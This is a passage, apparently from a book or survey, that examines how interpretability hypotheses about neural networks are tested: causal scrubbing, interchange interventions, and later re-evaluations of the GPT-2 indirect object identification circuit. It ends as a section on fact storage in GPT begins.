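Suppose a network receives three random bits, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, and outputs *z*₁ XOR (*z*₂ AND *z*₃). AND gives the product *z*₂*z*₃, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Counting correct answers is simpler here than measuring loss. The unmodified network gets 100 per cent right, and shuffling its outputs reduces this to 50 per cent.

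If only *z*₁ matters, researchers may take *z*₂ and *z*₃ from any other input. The answer stays correct as long as the product is the same before and after the swap. The product is 1 a quarter of the time, so the old and new products are both 1 with probability 1/16 and both 0 with probability 9/16. The network is therefore right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the hypothesis recovers (62.5 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 25 per cent.

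Under the hypothesis that *z*₁ and the product matter, researchers may exchange the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) for one another, but not for (1, 1). None of these swaps changes the answer, so this hypothesis recovers 100 per cent. The hypothesis that everything matters also recovers 100 per cent, because it permits no swaps.

With eight possible inputs, there are 56 ways to replace one input's values with those of a different input.

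| What matters | Swaps permitted | Of these, swaps that change the answer | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 32 | 0% |
| *z*₁ | 24 | 12 | 25% |
| *z*₁ and *z*₂ | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| *z*₁ and the product | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If the hypothesis is true, no permitted swap will change the answer, so each permitted swap is a chance for it to fail. A change in the answer after a permitted swap is what Popper called a potential falsifier, and he compared hypotheses by checking whether the potential falsifiers of one include all those of the other. "Only *z*₁ matters" permits every swap that "*z*₁ and the product matter" permits and 12 more, so it is riskier. Claiming that less information matters always has this effect. "*z*₁ and *z*₂ matter" can't be ranked against "*z*₁ and the product matter", because each permits swaps that the other forbids.

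The score alone doesn't distinguish the correct explanation from the empty one, because a researcher can raise any score to 100 per cent by forbidding enough swaps. A reader also needs to know how many swaps the hypothesis permitted.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions Mr Dursley and later reaches "Mrs Durs". The model that Chan and colleagues studied splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs", which makes the model more likely to predict "ley" again.

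The standard account involves two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of "ley" now holds the information "preceded by urs". The induction head in the second layer attends to a position with that information and copies the token there. In transformer terms, the head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position, then copies a value from the positions that match. In the standard account, the query comes only from the current token, the key only from the previous-token head, and the value only from the token to be copied.

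Chan and colleagues tested this in a model with only two layers of eight attention heads each between its input and output. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads. The researchers used only texts ending in a token from their list of tokens for which induction tends to help. As they point out, this is equivalent to testing a weaker hypothesis that predicts nothing about other tokens. The list makes the hypothesis's scope definite, because anyone can check whether a text falls within it.

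The model's loss on these texts was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received activations from an unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase, first for swaps that affected only the query, key or value, then for all three together.

| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
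| All first-layer heads, but not how their attention varies with the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three positions for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left unaltered for query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads treated, for the query, as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
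| The same, with a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account failed as a complete explanation of these heads. Chan and colleagues described the experiment to some of the researchers who had written about induction heads at Anthropic and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they apparently expected the account to be incomplete and had a fair idea by how much.

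Chan and colleagues then revised the account instead of adding "mostly" to it. At first they raised the score mainly by acknowledging that more information mattered, which reduced the number of permitted swaps. The version that recovered 91 per cent left four heads alone without explaining what they did. They were happy with its score but not with how little it specified, so the next version specified what three of those heads contribute to the query and scored five points lower. This hypothesis was riskier, and its modestly lower score is a better result than the 91 per cent.

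The last revision accounted for cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after a quotation mark. Chan and colleagues call this revision "clearly somewhat wrong" because it treats several different exceptions as one. They also scored every version on the same pairs of texts, so some of the improvement may be specific to those texts. This effect is probably small with only six versions, but new texts would have been a more severe test.

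### Matching brackets

The second network reads a string of up to 40 brackets and classifies it as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and was 99.99 per cent accurate on the strings in the experiment. Chan and colleagues believed from earlier work that it applies two tests. The count test checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The horizon test reads the string from right to left and checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test at its rightmost bracket.

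The first formal hypothesis was that two heads pass on the result of the count test and a third passes on the result of the horizon test. The loss after scrubbing was 0.52, compared with 4.30 for shuffled outputs, so the hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the loss. Chan and colleagues then added that the two counting heads also check whether the string begins with an opening bracket, which raised the score to 93 per cent. They observe that one could not tell from the 88 per cent alone that anything was missing. The simple count test and the corrected one agree on most strings, so few swaps reveal the difference.

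The score fell as they specified more of the mechanism. The hypothesis that the counting heads get their information from a particular head in the first layer recovered 88 per cent. When they replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, they still recovered 84 per cent. The evidence for its role is therefore only the four-point difference, which is much weaker than it appears from the 88 per cent score alone. A hypothesis about how the network performs the horizon test at each position recovered 77 per cent, or 84 per cent with a more realistic description of how a first-layer head spreads its attention. Combining the explanations of both tests gave 72 per cent.

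This 72 per cent also depends heavily on the baseline. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent probability of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. That is less than half the scrubbed network's loss of 1.22, and the program would score 87 per cent on the scale that gives the scrubbed network 72. The comparison is a little unfair, since the scrubbed network remains confident when it is wrong. Chan and colleagues know that their baseline is worse than an uninformed but calibrated guess, and they chose it because they wanted to explain the particular guesses the network makes. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74 per cent of the time. After scrubbing under the combined hypothesis, the network was right 82 per cent of the time, which is less than a third of the way from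 74 to the original network's 99.99.

One hypothesis scored higher when it was made more specific, although this permitted more swaps and should have lowered the score. When Chan and colleagues divided the horizon head's input into separate contributions and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. The contributions contained stray signals that the string was unbalanced. Mixing contributions from several strings diluted these signals, so the network made fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues do not accept the improvement as genuine, because the more specific hypothesis also permits drawing all the contributions from the same string, which brings the score back to 77 per cent. The algorithm picks permitted swaps at random, so it can miss the ones that would lower the score most.

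### How a false hypothesis can pass

Errors in a hypothesis can cancel each other out. Chan and colleagues imagine a model in which an induction head adds 10 to the score for the correct next token, another head subtracts 3, and the remaining components add 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that mentions only the induction head appears to explain the whole score. They don't expect such exact cancellation often, but warn that it could happen if a researcher keeps adding helpful components to a hypothesis until it accounts for the whole effect and then stops.

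A hypothesis can also give the network information it doesn't have. In another of their examples, a model is asked for a bit it cannot predict, and it can answer "I don't know" for 0 points. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses only in easy rounds, where guessing gains points on average, and it averages 0.25 points over both kinds of round.

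Suppose someone proposes that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. This is false, but it permits researchers to replace a hard round with any round that has the same answer according to the hypothesis. About half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that answer. So the scrubbed model is right in half the hard rounds and never wrong in them, and its average rises to about 2.6 points. This increase comes from the researcher using the correct answers to choose the swaps, but it is attributed to the model.

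Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish some hypotheses, because it tests only how a hypothesis groups inputs. In the three-bit network, "this component computes *z*₂ AND *z*₃" and "this component computes the opposite of *z*₂ AND *z*₃" group the inputs in the same way, so they permit the same swaps and always get the same score. Chan and colleagues accept that they are testing a weaker claim than researchers would like to make. They also allow researchers to redraw the network's diagram in any form that computes the same outputs, which they consider one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

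Chan and colleagues had hoped for something like a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they now doubt that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They propose instead that an adversary try to add details to the hypothesis. If including some neglected connection changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the cancelling example, the adversary would point to the head that subtracts 3. They had no solution for cases where the adversary wants to redraw the network in a way that is incompatible with the original diagram. There is also no set percentage at which a hypothesis passes, and later researchers have tried to fill this gap with statistical tests of published circuits.

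### Swaps that should change the answer

The swaps in causal scrubbing are supposed to be harmless. Researchers can also choose a swap that should change the output, and predict the new output. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a certain component, and then adds the third.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers hypothesize that one component holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 15, and the component should hold 4 + 5 = 9. If researchers insert the component's activation from the second run into the first, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. That output would be unlikely if the component were unrelated to the sum of the first two numbers. This kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, is activation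 patching with an exact prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present a more general theory that covers these experiments. They treat the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models, one detailed and one simple. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Geiger and colleagues want to prevent "just-so" stories, in which a plausible algorithm has no connection with what happens inside the network. They use the theory to describe causal scrubbing, ablation, sparse autoencoders and other methods. They argue that claims about a network's structure can meet "the highest standard of rigorous falsification"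 because researchers can measure and change every part of the network exactly.

To make a corresponding change in the network, researchers need to know where the network stores each variable, which may not be in a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and translate back. The translation must be reversible so that no information is lost. With a rotation, for example, researchers swap activity along directions instead of in individual neurons. Researchers often train the translation so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

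### When every algorithm fits

This training raises the question of how complicated the translation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. Their theorem applies to swaps whose values come from possible inputs, and it has four further assumptions:

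- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough, and has its parts in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

If every input produces different activations at a layer, those activations identify the input. An unrestricted translation can therefore recover the input, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and assign each to its own coordinates. A swap may then create a combination of values that no real input produces. Whoever constructs the translation can map this combination back to activations that make the later layers give the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

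For example, an algorithm could compute the three-bit network's output as (*z*₁ XOR *z*₂) XOR (*z*₂ AND NOT *z*₃), without ever computing *z*₂ AND *z*₃. Under the theorem's assumptions, one translation aligns the network perfectly with this algorithm and another aligns it perfectly with the original one. As with the claim that some direction represents truthfulness, a failed search could not refute the claim that some translation aligns the network with this algorithm. Given the theorem, confirming that claim would also give researchers no information about which algorithm the network uses.

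A translation that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Given four vectors, a small network had to decide whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. With rotations, the variables for these intermediate answers were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a more flexible, non-linear translation, this difference disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher would therefore have had reason to single out the early layers as holding the variables in a usable form only when using rotations.

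They then applied the most complex translation to a network with random weights, which had never learned the task, and interchange intervention accuracy still exceeded 80 per cent. They also tested language models from the Pythia family on a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. With random weights, models of every size reached perfect or nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy, although only the two largest learned the task when trained. The theorem covers only networks that solve their task, so these random networks show that the problem extends beyond the cases it addresses.

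One algorithm proposed for the equality task begins by copying the first vector. It did not fit, and its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all the translations. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a translation network that was too small, and further experiments suggested that the necessary information was present. This explanation keeps the theorem relevant by changing an auxiliary assumption, but the result also shows that a limited translation can fail in practice.

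Testing a translation on new inputs of the same kind as its training examples is not enough to answer the objection. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a translation will work on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe the one in the proof as extreme overfitting. But in their experiments they measured accuracy on held-out examples, and random networks still passed. A flexible translation can apparently learn to do much of the computation itself, and the swaps then provide more information about the translation than about the network.

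A more effective reply is to restrict the translation. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer translation was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, including before training began. Rotations came close to that only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. So an alignment found with a rotation can be evidence that training produced something. The simplest translation that succeeds is also informative, since simpler ones became sufficient as training went on.

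Sutter and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, because researchers have found evidence that networks represent some properties non-linearly. They compare the problem to an older debate about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A complex probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Researchers suggested measuring how much a probe could memorise, or penalising it for its complexity, but never agreed on a standard.

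A researcher who permits only rotations can therefore test the specific claim that the network carries out a given algorithm and stores its variables along directions. If the swaps fail, she can reject that combined claim, but she can't tell whether the network uses a different algorithm or stores this one's variables in a form that no rotation can isolate.

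## Indirect object identification: a circuit tested by later studies

Geiger and colleagues start with an algorithm and look for it in a network. Many researchers instead pick a task, find the components that carry it out, and then work out which algorithm those components follow. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, while the subject, John, appears twice.

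The hypothesis specifies which attention heads perform indirect object identification and what each one does, so it is much more precise than the claim that some set of heads does the task. Other researchers have since tested it with different ablations, prompts and statistics.

### The task and the proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. The researchers subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

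They proposed that the model follows three steps:

1. Find all the names (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

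| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following that name |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that mark to send the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
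| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

Some of these roles implied predictions that could easily have failed. A name mover should copy any name it attends to, so Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three name movers would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

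They also measured what the S-inhibition heads pass on. One signal identifies the repeated name and the other its position. Inserting these heads' activations from altered sentences let them change each signal separately, and the results roughly fitted a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

Here *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. The name signal *t* is 1 for the original, 0 for one from an unrelated name, and −1 for a reversed one. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now gave John the higher probability. The second step of the algorithm therefore depends more on where the repeated name appeared than on which name it was. The formula was fitted to these same six measurements, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new ones would be.

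### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the whole circuit. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the full model *M*. Let *F*(*C*) be the average when only the circuit *C* works normally and the activations of all other heads are replaced with averages over sentences that contain three different names. *C*∖*K* is the circuit without the heads in the set *K*.

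- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of its other heads for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large.

The faithfulness score was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

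The completeness criterion tests whether a circuit omits parts of the model that duplicate its work. If two parts do the same job in parallel, a circuit can be faithful with only one of them, but ablating that part would disable the circuit and not the model. The criterion requires the circuit and the model to score similarly after the same ablation, for each of the roughly 67 million subsets of the circuit's 26 heads, so one large difference is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete. The differences were small for random subsets and whole classes of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subsets, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition, and they acknowledge that it fails the most challenging tests.

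Minimality is easier to satisfy, because each head needs only one suitable set *K* and "large" has no fixed threshold. Every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference when tested with the set chosen for it.

They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, which they call comparable to that of the full circuit. Faithfulness alone is therefore no reason to prefer 26 heads to half as many. The larger circuit did better when they ablated random subsets and whole classes of heads, but their search for the worst subsets found similarly large failures in both circuits.

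All three criteria concern only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the layers of neurons between the attention layers intact when testing the criteria, although the model could not do the task when they ablated all of those layers except the first.

### Backup heads: discovery or rescue?

If the name movers copy the answer to the output, ablating all three should make the model perform much worse. The researchers were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, and concluded that other heads had taken over the copying.

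Ablating an irrelevant head also leaves the output unchanged, so with this explanation alone, a defender could excuse any failed ablation by saying that something else had replaced the head. After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching to find which heads now affected the output. They selected eight and described what each attends to and copies. This makes the explanation testable. For example, it implies that ablating the name movers and these eight heads together should do much more damage than ablating the name movers alone.

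The discovery of these heads is real, but the evidence does not fully support the name "backup name movers". Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the last two respond mainly to John. Wang and colleagues selected the eight because each had an effect size of at least 2 per cent, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery, since they lowered the right name's score less than before and one of them began to raise it.

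It is even less clear why the heads compensate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors spare capacity. If they are right, models trained without dropout should compensate less, but they did not make that comparison.

Accepting backup heads also weakens the original hypothesis from the claim that the name movers are necessary for the task to the claim that they do most of the copying when the model is intact. Ablating them can't refute the weaker claim, so the evidence for it comes from path patching in the intact model.

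### What the 87 per cent depends on

The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recalculated it with other methods. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result worried them because they considered ablating connections in this way the test closest to the original hypothesis.

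Other changes lowered the score, such as ablating at every token position or using activations from another sentence instead of averages. The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 for both, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. Calculating the percentages first gives 75 and 300, with an average of 187.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure on their data too.

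In this example, the circuit scores 100 per cent even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in the real circuit, whose scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Those extreme values are probably weak evidence about the circuit, because the percentage becomes enormous when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which is too wide a range for an explanation of how the model handles each sentence.

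Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the hypothesis only has to explain how the model chooses between names. Replacing them with zeros removes this shared information too, so the hypothesis also has to explain how the model predicts that a name comes next.

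They demonstrated the difference on a small transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another input does not, because the positions are the same in both. So whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on the ablation method. The claim that a circuit performs a task is incomplete until its author specifies what should happen to the rest of the network.

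### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

Even with a fixed method, 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what score would count as failure. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues addressed this with five statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). In the first three, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject the null. In the last two, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is not clearly better than a random one, so a circuit passes if the data reject it.

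| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random input, the circuit outperforms the model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | Not rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a randomly added one does, over 90 per cent of the time | Not rejected for any connection |
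| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time | Rejected |

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits, two from transformers compiled from known programs and four from trained models. The four from trained models were the indirect object circuit, an induction circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

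| Circuit | Inputs on which it outperforms the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Identical to the model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Reported inconsistently |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections were significant.

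The indirect object circuit failed all three strict tests. Its failure on minimality does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who used a different criterion. They required each head to matter after some other heads had been removed, while Shi and colleagues required each connection to matter with the rest of the circuit intact. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections with little effect on faithfulness.

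The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would therefore fail, while one that was far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit may also pass the equivalence or independence test only because there were too few data to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens.

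The comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, whether the random circuit was drawn from the whole model or only from the part outside the indirect object circuit. The induction and greater-than circuits passed both versions of this test, while the docstring circuit passed only when the random circuit was drawn from outside it. But removing everything did less damage than removing the indirect object circuit or the greater-than circuit alone. This result disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from altered prompts, which is another sign of how much the choice of ablation method matters.

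### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Researchers can test a claim about an algorithm without ablating anything, by using inputs that the algorithm should get wrong. Wang and colleagues added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. Both names are then repeated, so the algorithm's second step removes both and leaves no answer.

The model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John, so that Mary still occurred only once, the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone could not explain the errors. The prediction that repeating Mary would cause errors was risky and proved correct, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts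 without knowing the circuit. But the three steps cannot explain why the model still gave Mary the higher probability in more than three-quarters of the prompts that repeated her name.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the full model and the isolated circuit on similar prompts that mentioned Mary two or three times. They predicted that the circuit would choose John when Mary appeared three times, because they assumed it suppresses the most frequent name. Wang and colleagues never stated that rule. Their algorithm removes every repeated name, so it gives no answer for either kind of prompt.

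| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | Not needed |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit did well on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve, and much better than the model it is meant to explain. On prompts with three mentions, its logit difference was 259 per cent of the model's.

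Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original sentences only John is repeated, so the circuit keeps the paths from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads and replaces those from other words with averages. On the new prompts, this removes the signal that Mary is repeated too, so the circuit suppresses only John and answers Mary. The answer therefore comes from the researchers' choice of which paths to keep, much as it can come from a false hypothesis in causal scrubbing. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to both repeated names.

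They then restored the missing paths from the extra mentions of Mary, which added 10 connections to the original 110 for two mentions and 20 for three. The extended circuits scored lower than the original one, as they should, and reached 77 and 79 per cent of the model's logit difference. The large overlap in connections is unsurprising because they built these circuits by adding to the old one. Path patching on the new prompts also singled out the same name movers and S-inhibition heads again, which is stronger evidence than the overlap.

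The claim about which heads perform the task therefore remained accurate on new prompts, with specific additions to the circuit, but the three-step algorithm at best describes what the heads do when only one name is repeated. How the model chooses between two repeated names remains partly unexplained. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when Mary comes first, and Nainani and colleagues suspect the cause is a previous token head that attends mainly to the name that appeared first.

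### Several explanations that pass the same tests

These studies tested whether one circuit was right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria could pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

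Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, meaning ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fitted the activations. Starting from algorithms, they tested two and found perfect alignments for both, 159 in total. In these alignments, every swap of activations gave the output the algorithm predicted.

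Such algorithms can calculate different intermediate values even though they always give the same answer. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one bit is 1, and not both" or as "the first bit is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Sutter and colleagues later showed that a flexible enough translation can align a network with almost any algorithm. Here, several algorithms fitted even with simple translations that assigned ranges of neuron activations to 0 or 1.

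Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This broad definition counts two circuits that differ by one redundant neuron as incompatible, so the total of more than 45,000 explanations makes the disagreement look larger than it is. But two algorithms that both pass every test are enough to show that the tests can't identify the right one.

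The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some reason to hope that models trained on many tasks have fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

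Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers who only want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, much as physicists use two different formulations of classical mechanics that predict the same results. A researcher who says "this network computes XOR in this way" makes a stronger claim. Even if her hypothesis is precise and has passed demanding tests, those tests support it only over rivals that would have failed them.

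### The same task in 2026

GPT-2 small was tiny even by the standards of 2022, and Wang and colleagues' brief look at the next larger GPT-2 suggested that its heads behave in more complex ways. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small fails on some prompts, and reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3 per cent compares only the two names. The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be recalling it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that circuits are only one way to model a network's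 mechanisms, though interest in them has grown.

Many researchers now find circuits with automatic search methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task to test whether two people using the same tool would reach the same conclusion. Mahale ran the test because European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. Before running the main experiment, Mahale registered a plan that combined published options for seven choices, including the search objective, the ablation and the measure of success. The combinations gave 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

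Fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit mainly in the early layers (41.1 per cent of analyses), and the second most common described a small circuit mainly in the late layers (28.5 per cent). Mahale says these two statements contradict each other, but a small circuit might keep only the last steps of the same mechanism, since Wang and colleagues' circuit has duplicate token heads in early layers and name movers in late ones.

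Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, with size left out of the statement, the rate fell to 27.1 per cent. Fixing the ablation lowered the original rate only to 70.1 per cent, so the explanation that Miller and colleagues' argument might suggest, that different ablations test different things, can't account for all of the disagreement. Fixing the measure of success lowered the original rate more than fixing any other choice, but only to 59.4 per cent.

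In Mahale's data, pairs of circuits were right or wrong on the same prompts hardly more often than expected by chance, given each circuit's accuracy. This counts against the possible objection that the circuits look different but do the same thing. Mahale attributes that view to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which found structurally distinct circuits that carry out the same computation. Poor circuits may explain part of the low agreement, since a third of those compared had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size apparently chose the right name only about half the time. But agreement beyond chance was also very low among the largest and most accurate circuits.

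Mahale lists several conclusions that the study does not support. Among circuits of equal size, those found by the search gave conflicting statements less often than random ones did (27 per cent of pairs against 42), so the study doesn't show that they are no better than random. Nor does it show that the search keeps finding one mechanism and describing it in different words, or that the statements differ while the mechanisms agree. Random seeds don't explain the conflicts, since fixing them made almost no difference. Mahale makes no claim about larger models. The study doesn't directly test the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand, because all its circuits came from automatic search. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of a different design, with criteria for success and failure fixed in advance, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August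 2026.

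## Fact storage: a claim about location tested by editing

The indirect object task only requires a model to choose between names in the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model needs a fact it learned in training, which must be somewhere in its weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposes where in the weights such facts are stored.

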